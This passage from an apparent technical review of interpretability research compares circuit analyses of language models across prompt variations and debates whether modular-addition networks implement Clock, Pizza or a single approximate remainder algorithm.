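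They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. The distance between two circuits was the fraction of their combined signals that appeared in only one. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they formed many small clusters based on wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern cleanly.

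The two GPT-2 clusters share many heads, including L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), a Name Mover that copies the answer in both name orders. But between the two clusters, the signals L9H9 reads at the final "to" have partly opposite directions, and the signals it reads at the name are almost unrelated.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four GPT-2 heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as the second element in a parallel pair. Another head writes the same feature at "to", and L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name, "Justin", comes first, and L9H9 instead relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A rule that copies the second name would fail on this order, so GPT-2 can't be using that rule alone for both.

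The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers tested thousands of similar descriptions by having another language model use them to tell text that strongly activates a signal from random text. Median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2, 65% for Pythia and 60% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers call the descriptions suggestive. The difference in direction at L9H9 doesn't depend on them, but it comes from one representative circuit for each name order.

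Pythia's clusters may reflect smaller differences. The researchers compared a prompt about two people working at a store with one about two people commuting to a station. The circuits were very similar, but the second prompt contains the word "to" twice, and head L4H5 also marked the second "to" as the one that introduces the answer. Handling an extra word seems too small a change to count as a different method.

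The threshold may also contribute. It is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, which gives 17% for 15 tokens and 12.5% for 20. Wordings of different lengths therefore have different thresholds, so a signal might be included in one circuit and left out of the other. This is unlikely to explain GPT-2's clusters, because swapping two names normally doesn't change the length.

The researchers also traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese through mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in every language. When the researchers compared signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with how much their syntax differs and at 0.88 with how distantly related they are. Four languages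 give only six pairs, so these correlations are weak evidence. The languages also differ in vocabulary, and the second study shows that a change of vocabulary alone can make circuits look different.

### Circuits that differ without doing anything different

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the words. Their copying prompts put ten unrelated words between a sequence and its repeat. They sorted words by how often they occur in Pythia's training text and made four bands of 703 lowercase words each, matched for length. A fifth set drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. To find circuits they used ACDC, which removes a model's connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output. Three runs for each word set in all five models gave 75 circuits.

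In the largest model, two circuits from different bands differed in about 63% of their combined connections, but repeated extractions from the same band differed by only about two percentage points less. The extra difference between bands was small, though statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher with one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily have mistaken them for two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised but show no reliable sign of computing different things.

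Their main functional test starts from the core of connections found in all five sets. They add one band's other connections and measure the gain in accuracy on that band and on the rest:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other sets) / (gain on the band's own prompts).

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the added connections help everywhere, and one near 0 means they help only where they were found. In the largest model the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, so the transfer efficiency was 97%. It was at least 93% in the three mid-sized models and 81% in the smallest, which is bad at the task. Random connections added only 1–3 points.

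The paper describes the added connections as those that appear in only one band's circuits. However, in all five models, the gains on a band's own prompts match the whole gap between the core and the full circuits to two decimal places. The test therefore seems to have added every circuit connection outside the core, including those that several bands share. If so, the 97% is good evidence that whole circuits transfer between bands but weak evidence about the connections found in only one band. Other results show more directly that those connections achieve nothing alone and add almost nothing once the connections common to most bands are in place.

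A band's own connections still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their ablation method, which replaces values with those from an altered prompt, because the advantage disappears when they set values to zero instead. But the three largest models perform near chance under zero ablation, so an advantage would be hard to detect. With mean ablation, those models showed a larger advantage of 5 to 7 points, but it was too noisy to be significant. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

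Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 20 points lower on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues think this is because the rare-word circuits are bigger and contain most of what the others use. Their results on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, support this explanation. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on that task, and in four of the five models circuits transferred better from common to rare words than from rare to common. Transfer between bands was still good, with an efficiency of 94–99%.

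They also ran interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at the last token with the one from another prompt in the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, the answer switched to the other prompt's at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched changed this rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

This result is weaker evidence about routes than it looks. The figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was more than four fifths of the way through each of these models. The models' predictions have often settled by then, so the swap may only move a finished answer from one prompt to another, and two networks with quite different methods could produce the same result. The same swap in the first three layers never changed the answer. Swapping values would be most informative between these early and late layers, where the model has found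 the earlier sequence but hasn't yet copied the word.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did find one real effect of frequency. The models reach their final prediction in later layers for rare words, and the delay is largest in the largest model, at about 29% of its depth. So common and rare words could follow the same route at different speeds.

### A task that needs two routes

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two routes, to check that the test can find them. The first token of each prompt is one of two cues. With one cue, the model has to find where a given token occurred earlier in the prompt and answer with the token after it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table that it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

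They trained ten small transformers on an even mixture of both, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged only the copying rule, and removing those layers' MLP blocks damaged only the memorised one. The researchers then ran the same extraction and transfer tests on these six as on Pythia. The results were very different:

| | Same rule, repeated extraction | Different rules |
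|---|---|---|
| Shared fraction of combined connections | 79% | 21% |
| Accuracy when one circuit runs on the other's prompts | almost 100% | 58% |

The 58% is close to chance, because scoring compares the right answer with the one the other rule would give. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other (transfer efficiency was −0.06). The pipeline can therefore detect two routes when they exist.

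The two rules use very different routes, since one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The researchers also excluded the one network that learned both rules without separating them this way. Two routes that share most of their heads would be much harder to tell apart. The researchers say the control doesn't show that the pipeline would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

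The transfer test also has limited statistical power. It has an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band's prompts only if that advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. If 1% of rare-word prompts took a separate route that the other bands' circuits lacked, those circuits would lose at most one point on rare words, and the test would probably miss the difference.

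### What counts as the same part

Whether two circuits look alike depends heavily on whether one compares their heads, connections or signals. Suppose two circuits use the same ten heads and have 30 connections each. They share 20 connections, but only 10 of those carry the same signal in both circuits. The circuits then share all their heads, 20 of 40 connections (50%), and 10 of 50 signals (20%). The ACC++ researchers clustered their IOI circuits at all three levels, and the groups became clearer at each finer level. Comparing only the heads would have hidden much of the difference between name orders.

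Coarse units also distort tests of function. Suppose that head H feeds three later heads, and the search selects only its connection to the first. An edge-level test keeps that connection and ablates the other two. A source-level test keeps all three, because H is the source of a selected connection. This accounts for the 85-point inflation in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiments, where the core found in all five sets scored about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level in the largest model. The difference was 22 points in the smallest model. A source-level score includes the effect of connections that the search rejected, so two incomplete circuits can both look nearly perfect and therefore interchangeable.

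Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two other units, whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and individual MLP neurons. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, and extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. A prompt's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then measured:

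- **Reuse**, the average fraction of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 units and 17 are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 85%.
- **Necessity**, which compares ablating the task's circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 81% after the random ablation and 36% after the circuit's, necessity is (81 − 36)/90, or 50%.
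- **The specificity gap**, the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

With EAP-IG scores, median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. Taken alone, the neuron figure suggests that hardly any two prompts take the same route. The component figure is weak evidence that almost all prompts take the same route, because the component circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own component circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than ablating another task's. This specificity gap was 5.4 points with a second scoring method, relevance patching. The components that recur across addition prompts are largely the ones that recur in IOI and science questions, and a model presumably doesn't answer all of these by one algorithm.

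The component circuits consist largely of MLP blocks, especially in the Gemma-2 models, where these blocks make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. Each block contains thousands of neurons that serve many purposes, so two inputs may use the same block in different ways. The scoring method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

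Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their task, since ablating a task's own neurons hurt it far more than ablating another task's. But few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. This variation doesn't have to mean that the network runs many algorithms. In Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics, for example, two sums could activate almost entirely different neurons while the network combines their outputs in the same way.

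### Instructions and examples

We can ask a model for the capital of Japan by describing the task ("The capital city of Japan is") or by giving examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that many of the same attention heads are involved in both cases, even though accuracy can vary so much between such prompts that they might seem to trigger different mechanisms.

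They looked for heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task, and called these lexical task heads. On the capital-city prompts, one such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words like "cities", while other heads produce the answer itself. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task, and for a style of prompt if it qualifies on at least 10% of that style's prompts. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads qualified for both styles. The criterion is loose, so the 73% would be modest evidence on its own.

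Their exchange experiment gives stronger evidence. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts of one style, scaled them up and inserted them into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't indicate the task. Averaging removes the answer to any particular question but keeps information about the task. Outputs from instruction prompts and example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. Swapping this intermediate step shows more about the method than swapping a finished prediction would.

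However, these heads account for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so the two styles could still differ elsewhere. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that instruction prompts and example prompts use mostly different heads to produce function vectors, another kind of internal code that triggers a task. Whether the two styles look alike therefore depends on which part of the route we examine.

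Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the lexical task heads less strongly, and amplifying these heads corrected some of the errors. Changing the prompt may change how much each existing route contributes without creating a new one.

### Tokens, structure and units

The four studies differ in what changed between inputs and in what the researchers compared:

| Study | What changed | Unit compared | Similarity found | Exchange between inputs |
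|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | Name order, wording, language | Signals | Same heads, different signals | None between prompt types |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Connections | Different connections | Circuits worked across bands |
| Li and Subramani | Prompts within a task | Components and neurons | Same components, different neurons | Ablation across tasks only |
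| Yang and colleagues | Instructions or examples | Attention heads | Mostly the same heads | Averaged outputs worked across styles |

Whether a change to the input alters the route seems to depend on whether it makes a step in the method fail. Reversing two names changes which position holds the answer, so "copy the second one" no longer works, whereas copying a sequence requires the same steps whether its words are common or rare. The distinction between changing the words and changing the structure does not fully explain the disagreement about routes, because structure can change without altering the route. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from their prompts, circuits for the short and long versions shared about 54% of their combined connections and had a transfer efficiency of about 97%. Yang and colleagues changed the structure much more and still found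 heads that did the same job.

The unit of comparison matters at least as much. The two opening studies are compatible in what they show about heads, because GPT-2 reuses L9H9 for both name orders and the Pythia models reuse their copying heads for all bands. They can't conflict about signals, because Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't look for differences inside a component. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found the reverse of phantom specialization in the IOI results, in which one head can keep its general role while reading different signals, so shared parts don't guarantee a shared computation.

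They mainly criticize the IOI study for not testing whether circuits from one prompt type work on the other. Rai and colleagues came closest to that test with a pair of GPT-2 circuits, which averaged 0.00 on the name order they came from and −0.025 on the other, but both circuits fitted the model too poorly to settle the question.

### Testing for two routes by exchange

The positive control and the copying experiments support a test for whether two groups of inputs take different routes. Extract a circuit from each group, several times, and score every circuit on both groups at edge level. Let a₁₂ be the accuracy of group 1's circuit on group 2's inputs, and so on. Then

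own-group advantage = ½(a₁₁ + a₂₂) − ½(a₁₂ + a₂₁).

If one group is harder, or one circuit is better at everything, the difference cancels out. The result should be compared with the effect of swapping inputs between two circuits from the same group. The advantage was about 42 points in the two-rule task, where swapping inputs within a rule made almost no difference, and about two or three points in the copying task. An advantage much larger than the variation between repeated extractions is good evidence of two routes, if both circuits work well on their own inputs.

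We can exchange internal values in a similar way, by taking an intermediate result from an input in one group and inserting it into the same step for an input in the other. If the two groups share an algorithm, the output should be the one that algorithm predicts, which may differ from the original answer. For example, GPT-2 has a signal for which *position* to avoid. In "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to", the signal marks the first name. If we insert it into the same sentence with "Mary and John", it marks Mary, so a network that uses one method for both orders should move towards the wrong answer, John.

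Exchanging intermediate values between two groups of inputs can fail even if the network uses the same method for both, because it might store those values along different directions. Translating the values with a map learned on some inputs and tested on others would help to rule this out.

The exchange test also misses some real differences. Suppose component P produces the answer when the repeated name comes first and Q produces it when the name comes second, but each takes over if the other is missing. If we keep only P and test it on the inputs Q normally handles, P takes over and the answer is still right, so we would conclude that there is one route although the intact network uses two. In this example, measuring each component's direct contribution on both groups of inputs, with nothing ablated, would reveal the two routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that their results don't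 show whether the models contain several independent pathways, and say that testing this would require ablating several circuits.

Exchanging connections can't distinguish two routes that use the same connections. ACDC keeps or removes each connection for the whole prompt, so it doesn't distinguish a circuit that uses a connection at the third word from one that uses it at the tenth. The test also can't find a division of inputs that nobody has thought to try. Tracing a circuit for each prompt helps with this, because clusters of similar circuits suggest which groups of prompts to compare.

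A natural test in GPT-2 is to take the signals that L9H9 reads on prompts with one name order and insert them on prompts with the other. If L9H9 still attends to the name that a shared method would select, the two clusters differ only in detail. If it doesn't, but the signals do work when we move them between prompts with the same order, GPT-2 probably has two ways of finding the name.

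## Whether parallel copies of a method are one algorithm or several

A network can use several versions of one method on the same input and add up the results. Modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, is a good task for studying this because researchers understand unusually well how small networks solve it. They still disagree about how many algorithms the learned solutions contain.

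### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. The networks they analysed most closely represented each number a as a point on a circle, (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. Consecutive numbers sit side by side if k is 1, and 17 places apart if k is 17.

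The Clock algorithm adds angles, as people do when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. It gives each candidate answer c the score

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Adding angles this way requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. An attention layer can supply the multiplication.

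The Pizza algorithm works with the point halfway between a and b. On a 12-hour face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 9 and 7 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that joins 2 to 8. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The region nearest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name. The score is

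Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the two numbers are the same and 0 when they are opposite each other. The midpoints of 9 and 3, 10 and 4, and 11 and 5 are all at the centre, although the sums are 12, 2 and 4, so Pizza can't distinguish them. On the 12-hour face, the right answer leads the next hour by these amounts:

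| Sum | Pizza's extra factor | Lead under Clock | Lead under Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| 10 + 3 | 0.26 | 0.134 | 0.035 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |

Pizza needs absolute values instead of multiplication. The neurons in these networks output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise (ReLU), so two of them can produce an absolute value, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t, a few absolute values are enough to double the midpoint's angle, which turns the line's direction into the sum.

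### Circles that cover for one another

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight. They tested each network with only one circle at a time left in the number codes. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. That network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as Pizza predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

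The constant-attention network has six circles. Three do most of the work, and each of the other three, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas, goes with one of the main ones. The accuracy figures refer to different selections:

| What remained of the number codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two directions of greatest variation (one circle) | 32.8% |
| The six directions of greatest variation (three circles) | 91.4% |
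| The three main circles, without the accompanying ones | 99.7% |
| The three accompanying circles alone | 16.7% |
| All six circles | 100% |

The second and third rows both seem to describe the three main circles, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. An appendix gives 99.7% as the accuracy after removing the accompanying circles. Removing them may have left small remnants of the codes that keeping only six directions would have deleted. Either way, this network answers about a third of the questions correctly with one circle and over 90% with three. The ordinary network reached 100% with its first six directions.

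One reason for the improvement is that a single circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours on that circle. With 59 numbers, the right answer scores 1 under Clock and the next best scores 0.994. The constant-attention network's main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, so an answer next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If a network ran Clock on all three and weighted them equally, the right answer would score 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94.

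Second, a pair of numbers that is nearly opposite on one Pizza circle may not be nearly opposite on the others. For 4 + 30, the extra factor is 0.03 at frequency 17, 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so the circles at frequencies 3 and 44 supply nearly all of the score.

The accompanying circles address the same weakness in another way. Each goes round twice as fast as the circle it accompanies, and its score is

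−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w belongs to the main circle. When a and b are nearly opposite on the main circle, this adds almost a full point to the right answer. When they are equal, it subtracts a full point, which helps to explain why the accompanying circles are so inaccurate alone.

Removing these circles from the finished network lowers accuracy by only 0.3%, or about ten questions out of 3,481. They matter more early in training. After 600 passes through the data, removing an accompanying circle from a constant-attention network lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles form to cover the main circles' weak pairs, and that weight decay later prunes them.

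### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues wanted to sort many networks automatically, so they turned the differences between Clock and Pizza into two measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the code for a and in the code for b. It is the average cosine similarity of the two responses over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Pizza starts by averaging the two codes, so the responses are the same and the measure is close to 1. Clock multiplies the codes, so the response to one depends on the other. The constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary network 33.4%.

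**Distance irrelevance** is calculated from only the right answers' scores. It is the standard deviation among questions with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all questions. The result is 0 if the scores depend only on a − b, and about 1 if a − b doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary network.

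Zhong and colleagues say that Pizza networks typically score from 0 to 0.4 on distance irrelevance and Clock networks from 0.4 to 1. But to classify networks, they checked whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is therefore in the typical Clock range but on the Pizza side of the 0.6 threshold. When the two measures conflict, they treat distance irrelevance as the better evidence for Pizza and use gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock.

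"The Clock and the Pizza" blends ordinary and constant attention in different proportions to find out when each algorithm appears. More ordinary attention made Clock more likely, and wider networks needed more of it to learn Clock. However, several tries also produced a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention, 1,024 units wide.

These results cover only the networks whose codes formed near-perfect circles, about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues called the rest non-circular and left them for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes the non-circular shapes to the way researchers plotted the codes. Plotting one direction from one circle against one direction from another produces a looping curve, even though both circles are there.

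Networks shift gradually between the Clock and Pizza types as the proportion of ordinary attention changes. Zhong and colleagues take this to suggest that some networks are hybrids, in which some circles run Clock and others run Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites them as showing that the two can coexist in one network, but Zhong and colleagues' main text presents this only as a possibility.

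The measures aren't well suited to finding hybrids. In a network with two Clock circles and one Pizza circle, all equally strong, the Clock circles in theory give every right answer the same score, so all of the variation comes from the Pizza circle and distance irrelevance is 0. Real Clock circles also vary somewhat with a + b. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, distance irrelevance is about 0.31, which is typical of Pizza. If it is 0.3, distance irrelevance is about 0.70, which is typical of Clock, even though the mixture of circles is the same. Isolating each circle and checking whether its scores depend on a − b would be a more direct test.

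### The case for one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us replace one large modular problem with several small ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, a whole number below 91 is fixed by its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those with remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

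A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors, so a network can't use the theorem directly. The paper proposes that it does something similar:

1. Each neuron responds to a and b through waves of a single frequency. The sum of its inputs is cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n), where n is the modulus, f the frequency, and s and t are shifts particular to that neuron.
2. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to a group of numbers spaced at regular steps. With n = 66 and f = 11, its response to a depends only on the remainder of a after division by 6, so the group is exact. With n = 67 and f = 11, the strongest responses are still to numbers six apart (s, s + 6, s − 6 and so on), but they weaken slowly with each step. The paper calls such a group an approximate coset.
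3. The neuron raises the scores of answers in the corresponding group, centred on s + t.
4. All the neurons with one frequency together favour a group of answers that contains the right one. Each frequency favours a different group, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

The last step adds the scores from all the frequencies, so a wrong answer can do well on one frequency and still lose overall. The paper proves, using some approximations, that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of n. For a probability of one half that the lead is about 16% of the maximum score, the number of frequencies has to exceed the natural logarithm of n. This is 4.1 for n = 59, so five frequencies would be enough.

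The experiments support several parts of this. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted, in Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks trained on moduli from 3 to about 5,000. When the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves, the attention-free networks still answered every question correctly over a wide range of training settings, as did the transformers once the fits for the later layers included waves in a + b. With n = 66, which has exact groups, the networks favoured frequencies that produce those groups, as the analogy with the theorem would suggest.

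The weakest part is the definition of an approximate coset. An approximate coset can be any run of steps around the circle, of any length, so any neuron that responds as a single wave has one. The paper concedes that its proof is short because the definition is so powerful. The evidence that neurons have approximate cosets is therefore mostly evidence that they respond as waves, which is also true of the neurons in a Pizza network. The growth in the number of frequencies is a better test because it could have come out differently.

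Attention-free networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate input, without a learned code, are an exception. They use about n/2 frequencies, and adding a layer or a learned code reduces this to a handful. The paper doesn't explain why, and leaves open whether the networks with few frequencies learn something significantly different that researchers have missed.

The disagreement is partly about what "algorithm" means. Zhong and colleagues use the word for what one circle does with the two numbers being added. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses it for the whole network's strategy, and compares Clock and Pizza to two implementations of the same search procedure that store their data differently. Both uses are reasonable, and two networks could run the same algorithm in one sense but different algorithms in the other.

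### Pizza neurons as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues had shown that Pizza's neurons double the midpoint's angle mostly by checking their outputs on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explain how the neurons do it. They treat the neurons as an approximation to the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

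taken over a full turn of φ. (This leaves out the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron on a circle.) Each neuron has its own angle φ and supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. Its size is the neuron's response multiplied by its effect on the score of answer c. The network adds the rectangles, as a student might when estimating an area by hand.

The explanation requires each neuron's output angle to be twice its input angle, and this held almost exactly in the main network Yip and colleagues studied. The angles were also spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the rectangles covered the curve. The approximation error was 3–5%. From the weights alone, without running the network on every question, they could guarantee an error of at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency, which is loose but more than most interpretations guarantee.

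Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had the same main frequency going into and coming out of every neuron. Across those 100 networks, 82% of the circles had errors below 10% on all the measures used. The account therefore fits most of the networks well, but not all.

The network could be counted as running one algorithm or several. The same integral describes every circle, with only the frequency changing, which suggests one method with several settings. But each circle has its own group of neurons, so the network carries out a separate integration for each.

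Yip and colleagues' results also complicate the Pizza label. Their networks have constant attention, so they can't use attention to multiply, but the Clock formula still fitted the networks' scores better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. The 0.86 is weak support for Pizza, because the Pizza formula would explain about 81% of the variance even in perfect Clock scores.

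The explanation is that 84% of the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. These waves add a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which has the same form as the score of an accompanying circle. If its weight is half that of the main term, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos(w(a − b)).

It stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas Pizza's own factor ranges from 0 to 1. The two imperfect contributions therefore add up to something close to Clock.

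Zhong and colleagues had found that the accompanying circles did little by the end of training. The results may differ because they set weight decay to 2, while Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01. This would fit Zhong and colleagues' conjecture that weight decay prunes the extra circles.

A network whose scores don't depend on a − b does not necessarily multiply. The networks in Yip and colleagues' study should have perfect gradient symmetricity because they treat the two codes identically, but their distance irrelevance could be quite high. They might therefore count as Clocks by their scores, though they would count as Pizzas by how they combine their inputs.

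### Whether the Clock ever occurs

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further than their group's earlier paper and claim that Clock and Pizza networks also represent the numbers in the same way. They examined the inputs to all the neurons with one frequency, for every pair (a, b). Pairs with the same sum would fall at one point on a circle if the network had already added the angles, whereas the pairs would fill the disc inside the circle if the network only averaged the two codes, as Pizza does.

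Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in both networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. In both networks, the neurons were most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

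The evidence that both types start from a similar disc is good, but concluding that they don't differ goes too far. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remeasured gradient symmetricity on all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c instead of a random 100, the distributions for the two types overlapped but were still clearly different. The statistical distance between the types, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Both types were further from networks that add the codes without attention than they were from each other. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also respond directly to a + b, which requires some multiplication. The paper describes attention in these networks as a weak non-linearity.

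The two types therefore seem to differ by degree. Ordinary attention lets a network do some multiplication before the neurons act, and the neurons do the rest. This would explain the gradual transition without whole circles switching from one algorithm to the other, although it doesn't rule out hybrids. More recent work has not settled the matter. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but Clock and Pizza both use that layout, so the layout doesn't distinguish them.

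### What the count changes

We can describe a network with three circles as one procedure that scores every answer for each frequency, adds up the scores and chooses the highest. We can also describe it as three procedures whose outputs the network combines. The two descriptions can contain the same facts, just as a programmer would not call a program different because its loop was written out as three separate steps. Whether we count one procedure or three matters when a description leaves something out.

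For example, 17 + 17 and 4 + 30 both equal 34, but the numbers being added are 0 apart in the first sum and 26 apart in the second. The table gives the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, calculated from the formulas above with equal weight on frequencies 17, 3 and 44 and no accompanying circles.

| Network | 17 + 17 | 4 + 30 | 17 + 17, frequency 3 removed | 4 + 30, frequency 3 removed |
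|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Clock circles | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Three Pizza circles | 1.06 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Clock at 17, Pizza at 3 and 44 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The approximate remainder account models the network's scores as a sum of waves in a + b − c. It correctly predicts that several frequencies give a larger lead than one does, and that losing a frequency reduces that lead. It has no term for a − b, so it can't predict that 4 + 30 will be much more fragile than 17 + 17 in a Pizza network. To predict that, we need to know what each circle does.

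The frequencies of the three Pizza circles, and not just their number, determine which input pairs are weak. For 4 + 30, frequency 3 supplies more than half of the right answer's score, and removing it leaves that answer almost no lead over the others. Removing frequency 17 would cut the lead by only about a third, from 0.07 to 0.05, because its factor for this pair is only 0.03. To predict which answers an edit would break, a researcher would need a list of the circles, however many algorithms they count as.

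The choice of test also affects whether a circle looks redundant. In the Clock row, removing frequency 3 cuts the lead by two thirds, but every answer is still right. Someone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the network had a spare circle, but measuring the lead or adding noise to the network would show that all three circles contribute. The circles are closer to the ADDER gates that Chen and colleagues describe than to a main component with a backup.

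Counting each circle as a separate algorithm causes more trouble when we compare networks. Modulo 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, which give 3,654 possible sets of three. In Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, the frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. Two networks with the same training data but different starting points would hardly ever have the same set, and a comparison of shares could put them at the maximum distance. Schiffman's networks would also count as different, because they used different sets of frequencies to add modulo 53. Yet researchers who had worked out one of these networks would already know nearly everything about how another works, apart from its frequencies.

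Treating the frequency k as a setting avoids this. Two circles that run the same formula with different values of k would then be copies of one algorithm, and two networks would match if they use the same formula in each circle and combine the circles in the same way. The earlier proposal for comparing mixtures, which lists only methods that can do the task alone on at least some inputs, needs this addition. Otherwise a single Pizza circle would count as a separate method, because it can answer a third of the questions.

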